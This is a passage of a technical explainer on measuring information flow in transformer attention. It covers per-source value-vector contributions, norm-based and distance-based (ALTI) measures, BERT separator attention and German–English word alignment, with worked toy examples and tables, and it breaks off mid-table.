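# Value-vector contributions as measures of information flow between tokens in transformers

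## How an attention head's output splits into one vector per source token

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to make a prediction, usually of the next token. Most large language models are transformers.

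Attention is the only part of a transformer layer that moves information between token positions. So a researcher who wants to know how a model links a pronoun to its noun, or which sentence of a document shaped an answer, has to find out how much information attention moved and from which positions.

An attention head scales each source token's value vector by an attention weight and adds up the results, so its output can be split into one vector per source token. The weights are the most readily available evidence of information flow between tokens, and they are easy to extract and draw as a heat map. But a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes very little to the output. Since 2020, a line of research has measured the scaled vectors instead of the weights alone.

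### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer first looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. Each layer then applies an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector at each position. The vector for a position at a given layer is that position's hidden state, and it is called raw when researchers analyse it without splitting it into parts.

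The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Modern models normalise the hidden state from the residual stream just before each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The earliest transformers normalised after each block instead. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and similar models don't subtract the mean, and they divide by the root mean square. Below, x_j is the normalised hidden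 state that the attention block receives from position j.

### What one head computes

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. BERT-base, a model that much of the early work took as its subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Every head has its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn a normalised hidden state into a query, a key and a value:

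q_i = x_i W_Q,  k_j = x_j W_K,  v_j = x_j W_V

Here i is the target position, which the head updates, and j is a source position, which it reads from. The head takes the dot product of the target's query with each source's key and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension d_h. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum to give the attention weights α_ij, which are never negative and sum to one for a given target. A target can read only from itself and earlier positions in GPT-like models, but from the whole text in BERT.

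The head then averages the value vectors with those weights:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

This average has d_h entries, too few to add to a residual stream of dimension d. The standard design therefore concatenates the averages from all H heads into a vector of length d and multiplies it by a single output matrix W_O. In this form, the heads' contributions look hard to separate because they all pass through the same matrix.

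### The split

They are not entangled, and it takes three lines to see why. Cut W_O horizontally into H blocks, so that block W_O^h holds the rows that meet head h's entries. Multiplying a row of concatenated vectors by a stack of blocks is the same as multiplying each vector by its own block and adding:

o_i = [y_i^1, …, y_i^H] W_O = Σ_h y_i^h W_O^h

Now put in what each head's average consists of:

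o_i = Σ_h ( Σ_j α_ij^h x_j W_V^h ) W_O^h

Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, and the weights are plain numbers that can move to the front, so

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j W_V^h W_O^h

Each term in this double sum belongs to one head, one source and one target. The vector x_j W_V^h W_O^h is the projected value vector, which is the value vector after the head's slice of the output matrix has mapped it into the residual stream. Multiplying it by its attention weight gives the source contribution, which is what one head adds to one target from one source. A head's source contributions at one target sum to the head contribution, and the head contributions sum exactly to the block's output at that target. For a text of 128 tokens, one layer of BERT-base yields 12 × 128 × 128 = 196,608 source contributions.

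*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) used this form to analyse BERT and a translation model, and measured each source token's contribution by the length of its vector. Recent work on large language models starts from the same sum. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) derives it in the steps above, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) also adds the terms up over heads, which gives one vector for each pair of tokens in a layer.

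The product W_V^h W_O^h is a d × d matrix (768 × 768 in BERT-base) whose rank cannot exceed the head's 64 dimensions, so using it to run a model would waste computation. It is useful for analyzing two things a head does separately. Elhage and colleagues observe that W_Q and W_K together determine which positions a head moves information from, while W_V and W_O determine which information it moves and how that information enters the residual stream at the target. They call the two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

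The projected value vector has no index i, so within a given head, a source position contributes the same vector to every target that attends to it, and only the amount depends on the target. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors caused by this in a one-layer model, and they call them bugs. Suppose a head attending to an earlier "keep" raises the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The vector it copies from "keep" has to promote both endings, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

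### Biases, shared values and newer layers

Many implementations add a constant vector, a bias, when they compute queries, keys and values. The query and key biases affect only the attention weights. The value bias b_V enters the split, and Kobayashi and colleagues keep it inside each source's vector, which becomes (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O. Because the weights sum to one, the bias adds the same b_V W_O to the head's output whatever the head attends to. It could therefore also be treated as a separate constant that belongs to no token. This would change the lengths of the individual vectors but not the head's output, so two studies of the same model can get different results from this choice alone. The block adds any bias on the output matrix once, after all the heads, so that bias stays outside the sum. Many recent models, including Llama, PaLM and OLMo, have no biases in their attention matrices,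 as Ferrando and colleagues note, so the question does not arise for them.

Value sharing between heads is now more common than biases. In grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, the query heads are divided into groups, and all heads in a group use a single key head and a single value head. This saves memory during text generation because the model stores fewer keys and values. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern large language models. The derivation still holds if W_V^h is replaced with W_V^g(h), the value matrix of the group to which head h belongs. Each query head still has its own slice of W_O, as the notation in *TransMLA* (2025) makes explicit. Two heads in one group therefore use the same value vector at position j but scale it by different attention weights and map it into the residual stream by different matrices,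 so the number of source contributions is unchanged.

The split needs more care in some of the newest architectures. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 64-layer, 27-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, dated 6 November 2026. Only 16 of its layers use the kind of attention described here, with grouped queries and an additional gate. The other 48 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which use a form of linear attention that has no softmax over source positions. The split as derived therefore covers only a quarter of the model's layers, and in those layers an analyst has to treat the gate, which rescales the head's output depending on the input, as one more fixed factor.

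### A toy head

A small invented example shows how much attention weights and contributions can differ. It has one head, one target position and three source positions, in a two-dimensional residual stream.

| Source position | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Source contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.14, 0) | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.40 |
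| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.26, 0.3) | |

Source 1 receives 70 per cent of the attention but contributes the least to the output. Along the first axis, its contribution is negative and cancels about a third of source 2's. A heat map of the weights would show one dark cell, at source 1, so a reader who treated it as a map of information flow would pick the token that contributed least. These numbers are invented, but trained models do show the pattern. Cunningham and Muça Cirone give examples from Llama-3.1-8B in which the first token receives much of the attention and contributes very little to the output.

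### Why the output matrix has to come first

The length of the value vector v_j, which the model computes one step earlier, depends on an arbitrary choice in how the model's weights are written down. This is a drawback of measuring v_j directly, even though it has fewer entries and is already available.

Take any invertible matrix A of size d_h × d_h. Replace W_V by W_V A and W_O by A⁻¹ W_O. The head now computes

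x_j W_V A A⁻¹ W_O = x_j W_V W_O

which is what it computed before. Every head output and every prediction stays the same, for every possible input. The value vector, meanwhile, has turned from v_j into v_j A, and A can stretch it to any length. (A value bias, if there is one, has to change along with W_V.) The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this among the standard symmetries of multi-head attention, with one freely chosen matrix per head. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves it as a lemma and concludes that the output of attention can identify only the product W_V W_O, never the two factors.

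If A only multiplies by ten, all of a head's value vectors grow tenfold. Their order by length within the head stays the same, and only comparisons between heads become meaningless. A less uniform A can change the order within the head too. For example, if W_O in the toy head is the identity matrix, the value vectors equal the projected ones, with lengths 0.2, 2 and 3. If A then stretches the first axis by five and shrinks the second by five, the value vectors become (−1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 0.6). Source 3's value vector goes from longest to shortest, but the head still adds exactly (0.26, 0.3) to the target.

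It is less clear how much this matters for models as released. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied the version with a single scale factor per head. In the eight public models Kim examined, the matrices in each pair were already unequal in size, but modest factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. Model-compression tools can cause larger shifts, because they deliberately move scale from one matrix into its neighbour, knowing that this leaves the predictions unchanged. Kim was testing the practice of ranking heads by the size of their gradients, which rescaling severely disrupted. Across 66 comparisons of a model with a rescaled copy of itself, the median overlap between the two lists of top three heads was one in three. The same problem affects any measurement that uses only one matrix of the pair, since its result depends on how scale is divided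 between the two matrices, and that can vary without changing what the head does. Grouped-query attention reduces this freedom, because all heads in a group must share one scale for their common values, but does not remove it.

The projected value vector depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, so changing the two matrices without changing their product leaves the vector the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would also leave the model's behaviour unchanged, normalisation aside. This rotates the projected value vector but preserves lengths and angles, and the measures in use depend only on these.

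### The dispute over attention weights

Doubts about attention weights predate most work on value vectors and arose over recurrent networks rather than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included sentiment classification, diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries, and question answering. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

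Neither held reliably. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1. For one negative review, Jain and Wallace could move the trained model's weight from "waste", a plausible explanation for the prediction, to "was" and get the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

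Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and changed them separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the existence of alternative weights shows only that the original weights are not the sole possible explanation, though they may still be one. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, which makes those tasks poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. On a set of news articles, for example, a model with uniform weights scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights.

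Their most informative experiment gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to disagree with the original. But on the anemia task, the disagreeing model's weights did as well as the original ones. The debate remained unsettled. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both positions rest mainly on experiments, and some later work has found that the answer depends heavily on the task.

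The attention layers in that dispute also computed a weighted sum of vectors, and both sides argued about the weights. The split shows that the weights leave out the vectors they multiply. This is true under any definition of explanation, though the split does not settle which definition is right.

The problem of alternative weights also affects contributions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the problem also exists in transformers. A head's projected value vectors span at most d_h dimensions, 64 in BERT. Changes to the weights leave the output the same if they cancel in each of those dimensions, and they must also sum to zero so that the weights still sum to one. That makes 65 conditions. A text of 66 tokens or more has more weights than conditions, so some combination of changes satisfies them all, and if the changes are small enough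 no weight turns negative. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same head output, and each set would split it into different source contributions. The split is exact for the weights the model computed, but nobody could recover it from the output alone.

### Three limits of the split

The most important qualification is that the split takes the attention weights as given. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record the weights and then with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, attention is a linear operation, and the contributions account for all of it. In an ordinary run, the weights also depend on the source tokens, and the softmax makes each weight depend on every source token.

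In the toy head, subtracting source 1's contribution from the output leaves (0.4, 0.3), a small change. Masking source 1 before the softmax has a much larger effect. Its 70 per cent of the attention weight goes to the other two sources, whose weights rise to two thirds and one third, and the output becomes (1.33, 1), more than four times as long as the original. Source 1 kept the output small by taking up weight that would otherwise have gone to the other sources, but its near-zero contribution vector doesn't reflect this effect.

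A second limit is that, after the first layer, the vector assigned to position j only partly represents the word at that position, because earlier attention has already mixed in other words. Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT on 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus. They measured how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input embedding, and expressed the responses as shares. A token's own embedding had a median share of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30 per cent of positions.

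The shares come from gradients, which are a local approximation, and they do not show that the original word has vanished. Using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest match in the same text, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token for 93 per cent of last-layer states. A word is therefore a reasonable label for its position but a poor description of everything the position holds. The mixing may also be relevant to the older dispute, since the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that kept each word separate. Claims about input words rather than positions need a method that traces the mixture back through the layers, and several exist.

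A source contribution is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so ranking tokens or drawing a map requires reducing it to one number. Options include its length, its closeness to the output it helps form, the share it supplies along the output's direction, and its effect on the model's prediction. These measures can rank the same tokens differently because each discards different information. Length doesn't account for cancellation. In the toy head, the lengths of the three contributions add up to 0.84, but the output's length is only 0.40. Measuring by length also gives source 1 a small positive value, even though its contribution shortens the output.

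## Vector norms in BERT and in machine translation

Kobayashi and colleagues reduced each source contribution to one number by taking its Euclidean length, or norm. They write f(x_j) for the projected value vector with the value bias included, so the score of source j at target i is

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

The two sides are equal because an attention weight is never negative. In the toy head, the scores are 0.14, 0.40 and 0.30, the lengths in the last column of its table.

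If all the projected value vectors in a head had the same length, this norm-based measure would rank the source tokens exactly as the attention weights do. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much the lengths vary in trained models and whether they tend to reinforce or offset the weights.

### How much the lengths vary

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and recorded the weights and lengths in all 144 heads. Each sequence had at most 128 tokens and consisted of a classification token and two consecutive paragraphs, each followed by a separator token.

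They measured variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient averaged 0.22 over the heads, so a typical length lies about 22 per cent above or below the mean for its head. In the most variable head, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of the variation comes from the heads' own matrices. The vectors entering the heads have an average coefficient of only 0.12, but in every head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, f stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

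### Why attention to the separator adds so little

The vector lengths helped explain a puzzling pattern in the attention weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) had found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator tokens. If attention were uniform, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token text would receive about one sixty-fourth of it.

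Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. A head's weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight on some token. They noticed that heads with a clear function attend to the separator when that function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They doubted that separators collect a summary of each paragraph for other heads to read, because heads that update a separator put over 90 per cent of their weight on the separators themselves and so gather almost nothing from the paragraph.

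Their supporting evidence came from gradients, which showed that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention weight on a separator had very little effect on BERT's training loss. But the weights alone could not show why such a large weight had so little effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators contribute little despite their large weights, because their projected value vectors are short. They also computed the Spearman rank correlation between weight and length for each kind of token, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders:

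| Token | Correlation between attention weight and length of f(x) |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For separators, the largest attention weights tend to fall on the shortest vectors, while for ordinary words weight and length are almost unrelated. The correlations pool all heads and layers, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between heads. A map of the average weight and length in each head shows the same inverse relation for separators in most heads.

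*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to explain why a short vector makes the no-op possible. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a vector of length 0.1 and spreads the rest over vectors of length 1, the length of its output is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The residual stream at the target position then barely changes.

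Short vectors also explain the small gradients. With the other weights held fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to α_ij is f(x_j). The gradient of the loss with respect to α_ij is therefore the dot product of f(x_j) with the gradient of the loss at the head's output, and this gradient tends to be small when f(x_j) is short.

The right quantity for testing the no-op account is the length of f(x) with the value bias included, because a head that gives all of its weight to a separator outputs exactly that separator's f(x), bias included.

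"No-op" describes only what the separator adds. Its weight still reduces other tokens' weights, as source 1's did in the toy head. Heavily attended tokens also have short value vectors in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the attention sink's value vector in these models is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary token's.

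### Frequent words have shorter vectors

Separators, full stops and commas are very common in BERT's training data, so Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether vector length depends on word frequency in general. They rebuilt the training corpus, which is not public, ranked each word by frequency, and averaged its attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads. Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with vector length and at 0.06 with attention weight. Rank 1 is the most common word, so the positive correlation means rarer words have longer vectors.

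The special tokens and punctuation account for only a little of this. Without them, the correlation with length was 0.69 and the correlation with weight rose to 0.28. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of common, uninformative words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower weights. That is plausible for a model trained to fill in missing words, since "the" reveals little about its neighbours. But the evidence is correlational, because they did not lengthen the vectors of common words to see whether predictions got worse. The short vectors could also be a by-product of how the model represents frequent words.

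### Aligning German and English words

The BERT results describe the model's internals but give no outside standard for judging the measure. Machine translation provides one in the form of reference word alignments, in which human annotators have linked the words in a sentence to the words that translate them.

A translation transformer has an encoder, which processes the German sentence, and a decoder, which generates the English one token at a time. In every decoder layer, some heads attend to the encoder's final hidden states. The German tokens are the source positions and the English tokens are the targets, so the split works as before. Kobayashi and colleagues extracted an alignment by linking each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest norm.

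They trained a German-to-English model with six layers of four heads in both encoder and decoder, and repeated the training with five random seeds. During the test, the decoder received the reference translation whatever it would have predicted itself. The score was the alignment error rate, which Och and Ney introduced in 2000. If A is the set of extracted links, S the links that annotators marked as sure, and P the links they marked as at least possible, then

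AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Results are usually given as percentages, and lower is better.

There are two ways to match decoder steps with words. Suppose the decoder has just received "a" and is about to predict "student". In alignment with output, the analyst assigns the attention at that step to "student", and in alignment with input, to "a". Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads in early layers tend to focus on "ein", the counterpart of the input word, while heads in later layers focus on "Schüler", the counterpart of the output word.

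| Alignment error rate, mean of five seeds | With output | With input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norms, layer with the longest contributions | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Norms, head with the longest contributions | 87.1 | 35.5 |

For comparison, the statistical alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ have errors of 28.4 and 21.0. Norms beat weights with both output and input alignment, and with input alignment they also beat fast_align. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model with eight heads per layer, using norms instead of weights again reduced the best layer's error, from 49.3 to 43.4 with output alignment and from 38.7 to 26.3 with input alignment.

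The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of measure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain why output alignment is difficult in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. The decoder computes its attention before it selects the next word. If two possible translations diverge at that word, and the two candidate words correspond to different German words, the attention is the same for both and so cannot align both correctly.

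Chen and colleagues also reached an error rate of 20.9 with input alignment and attention weights alone, lower than the rate achieved with norms. They chose the layer without human annotations, by training a second model from English to German and picking the layers whose alignments agreed best. The two studies are not exactly comparable, since GIZA++ scored 18.8 in theirs, but their result shows that attention weights can give good alignments.

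### How much of the gain comes from the end-of-sentence token

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the advantage of norms mainly to the end-of-sentence token, which behaves in translation much as the separator does in BERT. It receives large attention weights, but its vector is short, so it rarely ranks first when tokens are compared by norm.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, tested a simpler remedy in the same German–English set-up. They kept the attention weights but set those on the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark to zero. The error rate fell to 39.3 with output alignment and 23.5 with input alignment, both slightly better than with norms. For this task, norms seem to do little more than discount one or two uninformative tokens, though they do so without anyone having to identify those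 tokens beforehand. In four of the five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, the token with the near-zero value vector was the end-of-sentence token, but in the fifth it was the full stop.

Their analysis also suggests that some alignment "errors" accurately reflect what the model does. In one example, "gentlemen" depends heavily on the preceding English words "ladies and", and the decoder's attention at that step goes largely to the final tokens of the German sentence. Little information comes from the German sentence because the prediction requires little. A method that must pick a German word for "gentlemen" will pick one even when every norm is small. The alignment error rate measures agreement with human annotators, which is related to information flow but distinct from it. Input alignment makes the two differ more because, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out, it shows how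 well the model matches a word it has already received and shows less about what influenced the next prediction.

### Long contributions in the wrong place

If norms measure how much information a head moves, the heads with the longest contributions should yield good alignments, and with input alignment they did. The layer with the longest average contributions had an error rate of 25.0, equal to that of the best layer, and could be found without reference alignments. The single head with the longest contributions had an error rate between 23.6 and 25.7 for four of the five seeds, but 77.5 for the other, which raised the average to 35.5.

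With output alignment, the same rule failed badly, giving error rates of 83.0 for the layer and 87.1 for the head. In one of the models, heads with longer contributions had lower error rates with input alignment (a rank correlation of −0.44) but higher error rates with output alignment (0.56). Kobayashi and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work.

Part of the contrast probably follows from the set-up. A layer's average contribution length does not depend on how an analyst matches steps with words, so both settings select the same layer. That layer aligns the input word well, so under output alignment each English word is matched with the German counterpart of the word before it, which is usually wrong. It remains unexplained why the longest contributions occur in a layer that matches the word just received, when the decoder's task is to predict the next one. A long contribution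 shows that a head added a lot to the residual stream, but not that this affected the next prediction.

### Combining the heads in a layer

An analyst can score a whole layer by adding up the heads' norms, Σ_h ‖α^h f^h(x_j)‖, or by adding up their vectors and then taking the norm, ‖Σ_h α^h f^h(x_j)‖. If one head adds (0.3, 0) from a source token and another adds (−0.3, 0) from the same token, the sum of the norms is 0.6, but the norm of the sum is zero.

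The norm of the sum is the length of the combined vector that a layer's heads add from a source token. Kobayashi and colleagues used it to extract alignments from a layer. They used the sum of the norms to find the layer with the longest contributions, and they averaged the norms over heads to compare token types in BERT. Averaging does not undermine the separator result, because the norm of the sum can never exceed the sum of the norms. If the sum of the norms is small, the combined vector must be short too. For ordinary words, the average may overstate what the layer adds, because the heads may partly cancel one another.

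### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues instead corrected the attention weights. They proved that many sets of weights can give the same head output when a text is long enough. They therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and called the first part effective attention.

A head's output for one target is aT, where the row vector a holds the attention weights for that target and the rows of the matrix T are the head's projected value vectors. If nT = 0 for some row vector n, adding n to a leaves the output unchanged. All such vectors n form the left null space of T, and effective attention is a minus its projection onto this space.

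In the toy head, the rows of T are (−0.2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The null space consists of the multiples of (10, 1, 0), since ten times the first row plus the second is zero. Projecting the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) onto it gives about (0.713, 0.071, 0), and subtracting this leaves the effective weights:

| Source position | Attention weight | Effective attention | Norm of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
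| 1 | 0.7 | −0.013 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

The effective weights still give the output (0.26, 0.3), but source 1 has lost almost all of its weight. The weights no longer sum to one, and one of them is negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights do sum to one. In the toy head, only the original weights both sum to one and give the same output, so this version would leave source 1's weight at 0.7.

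Brunner and colleagues found that the peak of attention to the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared when they applied effective attention to the Wikipedia data from Clark and colleagues. This agrees with the norm-based results, but the two methods can differ elsewhere, because effective attention depends on whether the value vectors are linearly independent, and a short vector can be independent of the others. BERT's head dimension is 64. In texts with fewer tokens than that, Brunner and colleagues found no null space to remove, so effective attention was identical to ordinary attention, whereas the norm-based measure discounts a short vector in a text of any length.

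In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. Effective attention gave less weight to punctuation and separators, except for separators in sentiment classification, but about the same weight to the classification token. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that this token also contributed little. The results may differ because Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, which trains it to make its decision from the classification token. Effective attention is slower to compute because it needs a singular value decomposition for every head and text.

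### What length leaves out

The main objection to the norm-based measure is that it ignores direction, so it misses cancellation and can even reverse the ranking of sources. Suppose three sources contribute (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1). The first two score highest but cancel completely, so the whole output comes from the third, which scores lowest. Such opposition is common in at least one current model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine between projected value vectors and the attention output in Llama-3.1-8B is centred near zero. They and others have therefore proposed measures that include direction.

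The objection applies more to findings of high norms than to findings of low ones. A vector's length is the most it can add along any direction, so a short contribution is small whichever way it points. The objection therefore does not undermine the conclusion that BERT's separators add little. But other contributions may cancel a long one, or it may point in a direction that later layers do not use, so a high norm is much weaker evidence that a token mattered.

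Whether a contribution counts as short depends on what it is compared with, and the BERT study compared contributions with one another. It left out the vector already in the residual stream at the target position and the layer normalisation that rescales the total. Kobayashi and colleagues added both in a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021).

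## Measuring the whole attention block and following it through the layers

An attention block adds its output to the vector already in the residual stream at the target position. If that vector is much longer than the heads' combined output, the block barely changes it. A map of the heads' contributions then shows where the change came from, but not how small it was relative to the original vector.

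Suppose the toy head's target is a fourth position that already holds the vector (2, 1), which has length 2.24. The head adds (0.26, 0.3), which has length 0.40. Source 2 still ranks first by the norm-based measure, but all three sources together change the target's vector only slightly. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore extended the sum to the whole attention block.

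### Fixing the normalisation's scale

The residual connection is easy to include. It carries the target's own hidden state, so it joins the term for the source position that is also the target:

u_ij = Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j), plus x_i when j = i

Layer normalisation is harder. BERT applies it to the total u_i = Σ_j u_ij:

LN(u_i) = γ ⊙ (u_i − m(u_i)) / s(u_i) + β

Here m is the mean of the vector's entries, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits without trouble. The standard deviation does not split, but it is a single number that the analyst knows once the model has run. Dividing every term by that number gives one transformed vector per source:

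T_i(x_j) = γ ⊙ (u_ij − m(u_ij)) / s(u_i)

These vectors add up exactly to the block's output, apart from constants such as β. Fixing the scale has the same drawback as freezing the attention weights, because the standard deviation would have been different without source j. Dividing by s cannot reorder the sources at one target, since they all share the divisor, but multiplying by γ can, since it stretches some entries more than others.

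Kobayashi and colleagues then compared what the other positions add with what the target keeps:

r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} T_i(x_j)‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} T_i(x_j)‖ + ‖T_i(x_i)‖)

In the toy example, ignoring normalisation, this mixing ratio is 0.40 / (0.40 + 2.24), or 15 per cent. The measured average was 18.8 per cent in BERT-base and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture but was trained differently. For attention alone, without the residual connection and normalisation, the ratio was 85 to 97 per cent. Each layer therefore mostly preserves a token's vector, although an analyst who looked only at the heads would conclude that it rebuilds the vector mostly from other tokens.

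Attention can still be important when the ratio is low. The ratio compares lengths, and a short addition can matter a great deal if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Attention is also the only way a position gets information about the rest of the text.

### ALTI and the distance to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept these transformed vectors but stopped measuring their length. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores a source by how close its vector lies to the block's output y_i. It uses the Manhattan distance, or L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

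d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

A smaller distance means a larger contribution, so ALTI subtracts the distance from the L1 length of the output. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that the scores at each target sum to one:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

In the toy head, without residual or normalisation, the output (0.26, 0.3) has an L1 length of 0.56.

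| Source | Contribution | Distance to output | 0.56 minus distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.14, 0) | 0.70 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The norm-based measure ranked source 2 above source 3, but the distance-based measure reverses them. The fourth column lists ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij, the amount by which the output's L1 norm falls when source j's vector is subtracted to give y_i − T_i(x_j). Subtracting source 3's vector lowers the norm by 0.30. Subtracting source 2's vector lowers it by only 0.12, because the first entry goes from 0.26 past zero to −0.14. The measure therefore tests the effect of removing a source's contribution while keeping the attention weights fixed.

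### Why not Euclidean length

Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the Euclidean norm. The first is that the transformed vectors spread out almost evenly in all directions, especially in the first layers, so two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the sum. The hidden states of models like BERT, by contrast, point in similar directions, with cosine similarities between randomly chosen tokens often close to 1. Length would be enough to rank the transformed vectors if they also pointed in similar directions.

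The second reason is that a few dimensions of these models hold disproportionately large values, which the Euclidean norm magnifies by squaring every entry. In a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, the large entry supplies about half of the squared Euclidean norm but only 9 per cent of the L1 norm.

Manhattan (L1) distance has the drawback of depending on the axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), whose Euclidean length is still 1 but whose L1 length is 1.41. ALTI scores can therefore change when the residual stream is rotated, while other measures of contribution generally do not. BERT's axes are not wholly arbitrary, since layer normalisation scales each entry separately, but the L1 score still partly reflects the choice of coordinates as well as the model itself.

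### What clipping hides

Setting negative scores to zero hides sources that work against the output. Source 1, for example, has a raw score of −0.14, which means that the output's L1 length would grow without it. After clipping, it has the same score as a token with no attention weight.

Adding the residual connection makes the problem worse. The next table gives the distance-based scores, again without normalisation, when the target position already holds (2, 1) and when it holds (−2, 1).

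| | Head alone | Target holds (2, 1) | Target holds (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Source 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 |
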